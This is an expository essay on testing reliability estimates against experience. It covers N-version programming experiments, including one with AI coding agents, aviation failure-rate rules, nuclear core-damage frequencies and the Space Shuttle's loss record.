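Copies of a program share its mistakes, so in N-version programming separate teams write different programs for the same job. The system compares their outputs and uses the majority result. If the programs fail independently, three mediocre ones can make a very reliable system. Supporters have suggested that this approach could reduce the need for testing.

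Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the answers against a trusted program.

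Most of the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst got about 1 percent of the cases wrong. If version i fails with probability p<sub>i</sub>, independence implies

P(no version fails) = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>27</sub>)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would be expected to fail together in 127 of the million cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

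About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Students 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes, and one of the most experienced programmers shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that people go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

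They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails, because the programs were short and all solved the same problem.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. He and his former students also said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those experiments had never tested for independence. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, a team that included one of the critics did test for independence and also rejected it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of the shared failures.

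Voting still helped in these experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reused the same specification but had AI systems, instead of students, write the programs. The systems produced 69 programs in three languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. The table gives average failures per million cases.

| Experiment | One program | Majority vote of three | Improvement |
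|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 | 17 times |
| NASA | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have had a failure rate of about one per million. The actual rate was some 30 to 40 times higher. Voting was still a worthwhile seventeenfold improvement over a single program, but an engineer who assumed independence would have badly overstated its size.

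The 2026 results show the limits of voting more clearly. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting had removed almost all failures except those caused by one shared mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If two programs in a group made this mistake, they outvoted the correct one. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' systems.

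These experiments don't show whether separate versions are the best use of money. The money for three programs could instead go to testing one more thoroughly or proving parts of it correct. Separate versions are more useful where there is a safe response to a disagreement between them. Swedish railways ran two programs for their signals in Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed, which works unless both programs make the same mistake. An aircraft in flight often has no similarly safe response.

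### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the number comes from. The aim is that aircraft systems as a whole should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the allowance:

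10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour

The limit thus applies to each failure condition separately, and the calculation works only if the list of about 100 is complete.

No manufacturer can test for such a rate. To observe r failures with n units on test, the expected time is

time = mean time to failure × r/n

A unit that fails once per billion hours would run for an average of 114,000 years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would shorten the wait to 11 years, but one failure is too few to establish a rate. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, seeing one failure would take 1.14 million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000.

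Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to try a method meant to save testing time, in which testers find and fix faults until the trend in failures predicts the required reliability. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Using several versions does not avoid the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably find no joint failures, and engineers who assumed independence would overstate the pair's reliability a thousandfold. Experiments can disprove independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they cannot show that it holds at the level the rules require.

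Some safety systems are exceptions because they have to act only rarely, whereas a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to meet their target. The testers would need realistic inputs and a way to check the answers. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of failure rates that are too low for manufacturers to demonstrate.

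### Why airliners rarely crash

Airliners are nevertheless very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight were fatal, or one in 4.8 million flights, and killed 394 people on board. The number varies a lot from year to year, with one fatal accident in 2023 and seven in 2024. Over the five years to 2025, the rate was one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, compared with one in 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

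If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, 5.6 million flights take 14 million hours. The accident record counts accidents from every cause, including weather and pilot error, so it is consistent with the goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. It is strong evidence against the view that unverifiable software must make flying dangerous.

Flight experience cannot confirm that a particular failure occurs only once in a billion hours. If all the world's airlines together fly about 100 million hours a year, they need ten years to reach a billion, and those hours are spread across many types of aircraft with different software. Suppose one type does a tenth of the flying and has a fault that causes a crash every 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The fault would cause about one crash a decade, and nobody could tell from a single crash that the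 estimate was wrong.

Much of aircraft safety comes from rules that do not depend on estimated probabilities. The FAA's 1988 guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1A*, tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure the aircraft can still land safely. Designers calculate probabilities mainly for combinations of failures, which they may dismiss if they are extremely improbable. AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reports that Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB during the battery investigation, credited the industry's safety to layers of redundant defenses. MCAS shows how an assumption can weaken such a rule, because the pilots were the main remaining defense after a single sensor failure.

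Airlines also differ in how safely they operate. In 2025, airlines on IATA's safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights and the others had 2.55, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. A reliability calculation for an aircraft's systems would not predict this gap, though the audit does not necessarily explain it either, since the two groups may fly different aircraft and routes.

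Finally, the industry learns from failures and changes the aircraft. After the battery fires, the FAA grounded US-registered 787s until Boeing had enclosed each battery in stainless steel and added a duct to vent smoke outside. The enclosure protects the aircraft whether cells fail once in 10 million hours or once in 26,000. Boeing also revised MCAS after the Lion Air crash, but the new software was not yet in service when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. A new model that reuses most of an older design benefits from such corrections, but the 787's batteries and MCAS were both new.

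## Reactor risk estimates compared with the accident record

Commercial reactors have run long enough for a rough test of the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues (2018) put the world's experience at about 15,000 reactor-years, for which the estimate implies 0.75 core melts. By then, three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, had ruined five reactor cores.

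### Testing for bad luck

If core melts happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution:

P(exactly k melts) = m<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>−m</sup> / k!

where m is the expected number. With m = 0.75, the probability of no melts is 47 percent, of one 35 percent and of two 13 percent, which leaves 4 percent for three or more. Anyone who thinks the estimate was right for the whole world therefore has to accept a one-in-25 run of bad luck.

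The test assumes independent events, and a single tsunami caused three of the five melts, so it is better to count three accidents than five melts. Counting five would lower the probability to 0.1 percent. However, all five melts count toward the average rate, because a PRA gives a frequency for each reactor. That average is one melt in 3,000 reactor-years, and Wheatley and colleagues give a 95 percent range of one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. With three accidents, the average is one in 5,000 and the range is about one in 24,000 to one in 1,700. The Reactor Safety Study's figure is just inside this second range.

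The 2018 paper's count of reactor-years needs updating. GRS, a German reactor-safety organization, reports 415 reactors in operation worldwide, and WISE (2026), an antinuclear group, reports 404 at the start of 2026. Eight more years at about that number add some 3,300 reactor-years, for a total of at least 18,000, which is the figure used in the table. The true total may be nearer 20,000, since the 2018 paper's regional counts add up to 14,900 without China.

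| Average core damage frequency | Expected melts | Three or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 27% | 4% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.9 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 740,000 |

International guidelines allow a core damage frequency of up to one in 10,000 reactor-years for older plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. The accident record is consistent with an average of one in 10,000 but very hard to reconcile with one in 100,000.

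The middle row is a little unfair to the Reactor Safety Study, which gave one in 20,000 as a median with an uncertainty of a factor of 5. Averaging the Poisson probability over that range raises the chance of three or more accidents from 6 percent to about 19 percent, and an error factor of 10 would raise it to 25 percent. For a median of one in 100,000, an error factor of 5 raises the chance to only about 1 percent.

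### Which reactors to count

Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors and never predicted how often reactors would melt down in Japan or the Soviet Union, though others applied its findings more widely. CCNR, a Canadian campaign group, quotes a vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada telling a public inquiry that the findings should not be significantly different for Canada's reactors, which have a different design.

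The test result depends heavily on this choice. All rows of the next table except the last use the reactor-years that Wheatley and colleagues counted by region up to 2018.

| What is counted | Reactor-years | Melts | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, by reactor | 15,000 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| World, by accident | 15,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 4% |
| World without Eastern Europe, by accident | 12,600 | 2 | 0.63 | 13% |
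| United States | 4,300 | 1 | 0.22 | 19% |
| United States up to Three Mile Island | 500 | 1 | 0.025 | 2.5% |

American reactors are the fairest comparison, and their record does not contradict the estimate. There were 95 of them in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so the American total has since reached about 5,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of one event in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one event has risen from 19 to 22 percent. One event in 5,000 reactor-years is four times the predicted rate, but one event is too few to tell the two rates apart.

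The last row looks worse. An online summary, *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, puts operating experience at the time of Three Mile Island at about 500 reactor-years. Ending the count at the accident exaggerates the rate, as with the 787's batteries, but a first core melt that early suggests that the reactors of the 1970s were more dangerous than the estimate implied. The study's two model plants did not include the Three Mile Island type, according to the same summary.

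Leaving out Eastern Europe removes Chernobyl from the accident count. Chernobyl's reactor differed from Western ones in ways that contributed to the accident, so the exclusion is reasonable for testing Western PRAs, provided the analyst also removes Eastern Europe's reactor-years.

Including early and experimental reactors brings the probability back down to about 0.1 percent. EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, partly melted in 1955, and a reactor at Windscale in England that made plutonium for weapons caught fire in 1957. These two raise the number of accidents from three to five but add little operating time, since neither reactor had run for long. However, neither was a commercial power reactor, and nobody building a commercial reactor in 1975 would have used their designs.

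A Bayesian test instead calculates the probability, given the record, that the true rate is below some value. The result also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. If every rate initially seemed equally likely, then after three accidents in 18,000 reactor-years, the probability that the rate is below one accident in 20,000 reactor-years is 1.3 percent. If every order of magnitude seemed equally likely, the probability is 6 percent.

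Analysts calculate rates of around one in a million for the newest plants. The first starting point gives about one chance in 230 million that the true rate is that low, and the second gives about one in a million. Neither result is very reliable, because both assume that every reactor has had the same constant rate since the 1950s, and the chance that this assumption is wrong is far greater than one in a million. Accidents at old reactors cannot refute a figure for a new design, but they can show that such figures should not be treated as a reactor's total risk, as the Fukushima Daiichi accident did.

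### Counting smaller accidents

Three accidents provide little data for statistics, so some researchers have added less severe events. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) used a database of 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009 that each killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They compared the distribution of losses with the curve that Rasmussen's team had calculated for 100 reactors.

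In the Reactor Safety Study, large losses quickly become very improbable. In the data they follow a power law,

P(loss of at least S) = C / S<sup>0.7</sup>

so a loss ten times larger is only about five times rarer. For events costing more than a billion dollars, Sornette and colleagues concluded that the calculated frequencies were too low by a factor of about a hundred.

They suggest that accidents grow in stages. If each stage leads to the next with probability β and multiplies the damage by Λ, the losses follow a power law with exponent

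ln(1/β) / ln Λ

If damage increases tenfold at each stage, an exponent of 0.7 requires the probability of passing each stage, β, to be 0.2. One small accident in 125 then passes through three more stages and causes a thousand times as much damage. An analyst who gave each stage a probability of one in 100 would have estimated that only one in a million would do so.

The factor of a hundred probably overstates the error in the Reactor Safety Study. The database covers many kinds of nuclear facility and includes damage to the plant and lost production, while Rasmussen's team estimated only property damage outside the plant, leaving out the cost of the ruined reactor and replacement power. Three Mile Island, for example, was very expensive for its owner but did little damage outside the plant. Sornette and colleagues' simpler comparison avoids this problem. At a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year,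 the high end of the usual PRA range, they would expect about one core-damage event, but they count three to five. For large releases of radioactivity, at one in 100,000, they would expect 0.1 but count two to four. They warn that these counts are too small to support broad conclusions.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) enlarged the database to 174 events and analyzed the frequency of accidents separately from their cost. For accidents costing at least $20 million, the rate fell steeply from the 1970s and settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, which uses a later version of the database with 216 events, gives nearly the same rate.

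The median loss per accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. But the largest losses grew relative to the rest, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of all the damage in the database. From these patterns, the 2015 study estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, as Chernobyl within 27 years, and as Fukushima within 50 years. If accidents occur at a constant rate, these estimates correspond to one every 14, 39 and 72 years on average. No accident as costly as Three Mile Island occurred in the decade after the study, an outcome to which the estimate also gave a 50 percent chance.

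Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, reconstructed a list of accidents from published work because no authoritative public record exists. They rated events on the seven-level international scale, on which Three Mile Island is a 5 and both Chernobyl and Fukushima are 7s. In five randomly chosen years, the historical frequency gives a 14 percent chance of a level 7 accident and a 67 percent chance of at least one accident at level 4 or above. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate, 400 reactors running for five years would have a 10 percent chance of a core melt of any severity, which is lower than the historical chance of a level 7 accident alone.

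PRA specialists have a good reply to these comparisons, and the 2015 study reports it fairly. Many PRAs cover only faults that start inside the plant during normal operation, so their results should be lower than the rate of accidents from all causes. On this view, the method is sound and the gap comes from its being applied too narrowly. This is a fair defense of the analysts, but a weaker defense of anyone who quotes their results as the total risk.

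Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, disagree that the method is sound. In its simplest form, a PRA multiplies the rate of starting faults by the fraction of time that the safeguards are out of action. The full expression is

core damage frequency = average fault rate × average unavailability + covariance

The last term, the covariance, is positive if faults are more common while the safeguards are down. Suppose safeguards are down 1 percent of the time, and a plant has 0.1 faults a year normally but 0.5 a year during that 1 percent, because maintenance work sometimes upsets the reactor. Multiplying the average fault rate by the fraction of time the safeguards are down gives about 0.001 per year, but the true frequency of faults with the safeguards down is 0.005 per year. Wortman and colleagues conclude that calculated frequencies are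 biased low. This seems plausible, but the equation alone does not prove it, because the covariance can be negative, for example at a plant that postpones maintenance when a storm is coming.

Another objection to all historical counts is that reactors change after accidents. The EBR-I accident led to a rule that any rise in a reactor's power must tend to reverse itself, and Three Mile Island led to full control-room simulators and plant-specific PRAs. A rate averaged over 60 years therefore mixes today's plants with ones that no longer exist. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem and still find stable patterns. Their data support both sides, since the accident rate fell sharply and then hardly changed after about 1990.

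### The argument that the estimate was too high

In the late 1970s it was unclear whether the Reactor Safety Study's risk estimates were too high or too low. Lewis and colleagues had left that question open but found the study's uncertainty range far too narrow, and the NRC accepted this. In January 1979, ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's chairman told Congress that the agency no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still wanted to use PRA more widely, mainly to compare designs and rank accident sequences. It told its staff that whenever they compared nuclear risks with others, they should mention how hard it is to have high confidence in risk estimates far lower than experience can confirm.

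The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, thought the reviewers had been too cautious. EPRI's *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1979) concluded that the study's risk estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could be too low by a factor of 4 at most. EPRI agreed with the reviewers that the uncertainty range was too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

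The factor of 12 comes from a short list of judgments. Erdmann and Kelly (1979), in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis V*, explain that EPRI's contractor had identified 27 items that the draft study treated inadequately, and had estimated the effect of each where it could. Only three changed the median probability of an accident:

- Experience would make reactors safer, by a factor of 2.
- Operators would rescue plants more often than the study assumed, by a factor of 3.
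- Better treatment of where pipes break and of steam explosions would lower the estimate by a factor of 2.

Multiplying these gives 12. The contractor also widened the uncertainty by a factor of 3 for scaling two plants up to 100 and by a factor of 10 for flaws in the analysis. It combined these as independent log-normal errors:

exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 10)²)) = 13

Most of the contractor's original staff had worked on the Reactor Safety Study, so they knew it well and may also have been inclined to defend it. Their judgments were not unreasonable, since operators at Browns Ferry had recently saved the plant by improvising, though operators at Three Mile Island had just as clearly made an accident worse.

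The revised estimate fits the accident record less well than the original. Dividing the original estimate by 12 gives one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years, or 0.075 expected in 18,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents is about one in 15,000. Averaging over the contractor's much wider uncertainty range raises this to 3 or 4 percent, compared with 19 percent for the original estimate averaged over its own range.

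The contractor also corrected the estimated probability that automatic shutdown would fail in a pressurized water reactor. Erdmann and Kelly report that newer failure data put it about ten times lower than the Reactor Safety Study had. Three years later, both shutdown breakers at Salem stuck, preventing an automatic shutdown.

The limit of 4 in the other direction relied on a different argument, which Lellouche developed for EPRI in *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981). Experience without a core melt sets an upper limit on the rate, and the limit falls as experience grows. After T reactor-years with no melts, the rate is below

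3 / T

with 95 percent confidence. By this formula, getting within a factor of 4 of one in 20,000 takes 15,000 reactor-years without a melt. Light-water reactors, the type the study covered, were far short of that in 1981. Lellouche's largest data set included US Navy reactors, and the argument also projected how much more experience would build up in future.

Parry objected that extending a record of no core melts to the year 2000 could show only that the assumption of no melts was consistent with the estimate, not that the estimate was right. Lellouche replied that the figure was still conservative, but mentioned newer results that raised the limit from about 4 to about 9 under special statistical assumptions. A companion letter, *Further Information on "WASH-1400"* (1981), conceded that the original approach did not hold at 95 percent confidence.

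Both sides were also wrong about the record. Parry's letter, dated June 1981, says there had been no core melts in light-water reactors, and Lellouche's reply does not correct this. About half the core at Three Mile Island had melted more than two years earlier. Engineers knew the core was badly damaged, but they did not get a camera inside the reactor until 1982 and did not see the melted fuel at the bottom until 1985. Counting this melt raises the 95 percent limit from 3/T to 4.7/T and the most likely rate from zero to 1/T.

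Lellouche's projection was otherwise good. After Three Mile Island, no light-water reactor melted until 2011. The limit of 4 was poorly supported when EPRI proposed it, but it turned out close to the worldwide result. Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is four times the Reactor Safety Study's rate.

### Estimates from precursors

Precursors provide more data than core melts do. Adding up their conditional probabilities of core damage gives the number of core-damage accidents that such a history would produce on average, and

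core damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional probabilities / reactor-years

Each of the two Salem failures, for example, counts as 0.0023 of an accident. Adding these fractions gives an estimate of accident frequency even if no core has melted. If, during 1,000 reactor-years, a fleet has ten precursors that each had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident and 50 that each had a one in 10,000 chance, the fractions sum to 0.015, and the estimated frequency is 1.5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years.

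For American reactors from 1969 to 1979, the NRC's estimate was 0.0023 per reactor-year, or about one in 430. That is 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, but much of it may come from one event, which weakens the evidence that the study was far too optimistic about the plants of its day. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1, although the stuck valve might have closed. At that probability, one accident in about 500 reactor-years adds 0.002 to the estimate.

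The estimate for American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, which Wheatley and colleagues attribute to new equipment and lessons from the accident. Their results by region are below. The third column leaves out the three big accidents and, for Japan, the near miss at Fukushima Daini.

| Region | Reactor-years | Estimate without the big accidents | Estimate with them |
|---|---|---|---|
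| United States, all years | 4,300 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| United States since 1980 | 3,440 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 740 |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

The figure for the United States since 1980 is close to the Reactor Safety Study's one in 20,000. It also supports PRAs' current estimates for American plants, which are below one in 10,000. Wheatley and colleagues think the true value could be as low as one in 100,000 at plants with good safety systems and little exposure to floods or earthquakes. The estimates for other regions are much rougher because the researchers had to infer the conditional probabilities from ratings on the international scale.

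This support is partly circular because NRC analysts calculate the conditional probabilities with the agency's own PRA models of each plant, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The first failures in each sequence happened, so their frequency comes from experience. But the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed must be calculated, and it can be too low for the same reasons as in any PRA. If the models understated each remaining safeguard's failure probability by a factor of ten, the conditional probability would be ten times too low for a precursor with one safeguard left and a hundred times too low for one with two left.

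Events that have not happened yet also add nothing to the total. In the row for Japan, South Korea and India, precursors excluding the 2011 tsunami suggest a core damage frequency similar to Europe's. Including the tsunami raises it almost tenfold, but an analyst adding up precursors in 2010 could not have seen this risk in the total.

Recent American results are reassuring, with the same reservation. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, and finds no significant trend in their overall rate. Emergency diesel generator failures may be an exception. They led to 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the program's record, but their ten-year trend is not statistically significant.

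Two of the 74 events, both losses of power from the grid, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The NRC categorized each of them as having a chance of more than one in 10,000 of leading to core damage. If neither reached one in 1,000, the threshold for a significant precursor, the probabilities for all 74 events add up to between 0.0003 and 0.003. Dividing by about 950 reactor-years gives a core damage frequency between about one in 3 million and one in 300,000 per reactor-year.

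That is lower than most plants' own PRAs estimate, but it is not a reliable measure of their true risk. One more event like the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, whose risk the NRC initially put at 6 in 1,000, would add at least twice as much risk as the other 74 combined. American plants had about one precursor of that size or half that size every five years in the 1990s and early 2000s, so a decade without one could be a real improvement or partly luck.

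## Space Shuttle failure estimates and the flight record

Reactor core melts are too rare to test failure estimates well. The Space Shuttle's record provides a better test. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights ended with the loss of the vehicle and its crew of seven. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up during reentry in February 2003. The loss rate was about 1 in 68 flights. With only two losses, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, but some estimates NASA relied on were far outside it.

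### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's 1986 report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

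Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the three main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

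These figures don't divide neatly between engineers and managers, since Rocketdyne's engineers were 33 times more optimistic than Marshall's.

Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' test record. In about 250,000 seconds of operation, the engines had about 16 serious failures, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least one surprise in 500 engine missions. Each flight uses three engines, but the Shuttle could survive some engine failures, and Feynman concluded that surprises alone made the risk at least 1 in 500 per flight. Known but unsolved faults would add to it. His guess was generous to NASA, because at the failure rate in the second half of the record, the next 250,000 seconds would bring six surprises.

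Management's figure had no such calculation behind it. Feynman quoted a February 1985 NASA safety analysis, which stated that for a vehicle with a crew "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". He asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The same analysis contrasted "numerical probability usage" on uncrewed programs with "engineering judgment" on crewed ones. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) reports that even after the accident, NASA's chief engineer used engineering judgment to put the risk at about 1 in 100,000.

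NASA also used the figure of 1 in 100,000 for different failures. Its Johnson Space Center assigned it to a failure of a solid rocket booster, management gave it for the main engines, and Feynman reported it for the whole vehicle. These cannot all be right. Losing either the boosters or the engines can destroy the vehicle, so even a two-branch fault tree would add the two risks through an OR gate, making the risk to the vehicle higher than either one alone.

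The flight record offered better evidence on the boosters. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, NASA might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 per rocket means 1 in 50 per flight.

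NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crews. Engineers do take more care when lives are at stake, but that care would have to make the boosters 2,000 times safer to reduce the failure rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100,000. Feynman added that a vehicle as safe as management believed would have had only trouble-free flights, whereas NASA's flights had already included near failures and accidents.

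### Damage treated as a safety margin

Each booster consisted of sections joined end to end, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. Feynman (1987) explained in a talk that the designers had expected the pressure inside the rocket to squash the rings into place, but it bent the walls outward and opened the joint slightly, lifting the rings away from the surfaces they were supposed to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which designed the boosters, discovered this before the Shuttle first flew. The second ring was meant as a backup, but the same movement of the joint could unseat both, so this was a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier.

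On several flights, hot gas leaked past the O-rings or eroded them. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA noted that the erosion on an earlier flight had reached only a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had not failed until it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman objected that a safety factor allows for unforeseeable loads and flaws in a structure that otherwise behaves as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they did not understand the joint.

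NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, in which the depth varied with the heat raised to the power 0.58. Analysts chose that exponent because it fitted data on a similar material, not because physics required it. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve, so an erosion predicted to be a third of the radius could easily be two-thirds. That reduces the safety factor from 3 to 1.5, before allowing for new conditions such as the cold on the day of the accident. The temperature that day was 29 degrees Fahrenheit, while the coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees, and cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. A ring could also leak without eroding much, which the model did not cover.

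Feynman found a similar pattern in the main engines. NASA had at first adopted the FAA's practice of certifying an engine for a given running time only after two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack, NASA set their limit at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Inspectors had found the earliest cracks at that running time, so NASA was no longer applying the factor of two. Two turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them, but NASA defended the limit by citing a third that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Finally, NASA stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades.

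Feynman conceded that this last step might be justified, since three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades and none had broken. He objected that each change in the rules made the engine look safe enough for the next flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalization of deviance. According to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct but concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. They had accepted a little more damage each time, and each successful flight made the next decision easier.

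Successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than NASA believed. Before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the 3/T rule used earlier for reactors, this showed with 95 percent confidence only that the risk of loss per flight was below 1 in 8.

### The pessimistic estimates for Apollo

According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, NASA accepted numerical risk estimates at the start of the Apollo moon program but gave them up because the results were so pessimistic. Paté-Cornell and Dillon attribute the pessimism to the technical mistake of using high failure rates for each subsystem, instead of average ones, to be on the safe side.

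When an estimate multiplies the success rates of successive stages, caution of this kind compounds just as optimism does. If a moon mission has ten stages and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the mission succeeds about 90 percent of the time. An analyst who cautiously enters 75 percent for each stage estimates a mission success rate of less than 6 percent.

The popular version of the story is more detailed but less well supported. Jones writes that a calculation put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent" and that NASA's administrator stopped the work because the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Both quotations are second-hand. In the 2002 edition of its PRA guide for managers, NASA introduced the story with "Legend has it" and gave no figure. In the 2011 edition, NASA stated as fact that early estimates for a round trip to the moon were disappointingly low and suspect, and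 that it then avoided such analyses for some two decades. The 2011 account seems sound, but the 5 percent figure is less certain.

If anyone did calculate a 5 percent chance of success, the estimate was far too low. Seven Apollo crews set out to land on the moon, six succeeded and all seven came home. With a 5 percent chance per attempt, the probability of six or more successes would be about one in 10 million. Jones argues that awareness of the danger made Apollo's engineers exceptionally careful, so the low estimate may have helped to prevent failures. That could explain part of the gap, but cautious inputs seem the simpler explanation for most of it.

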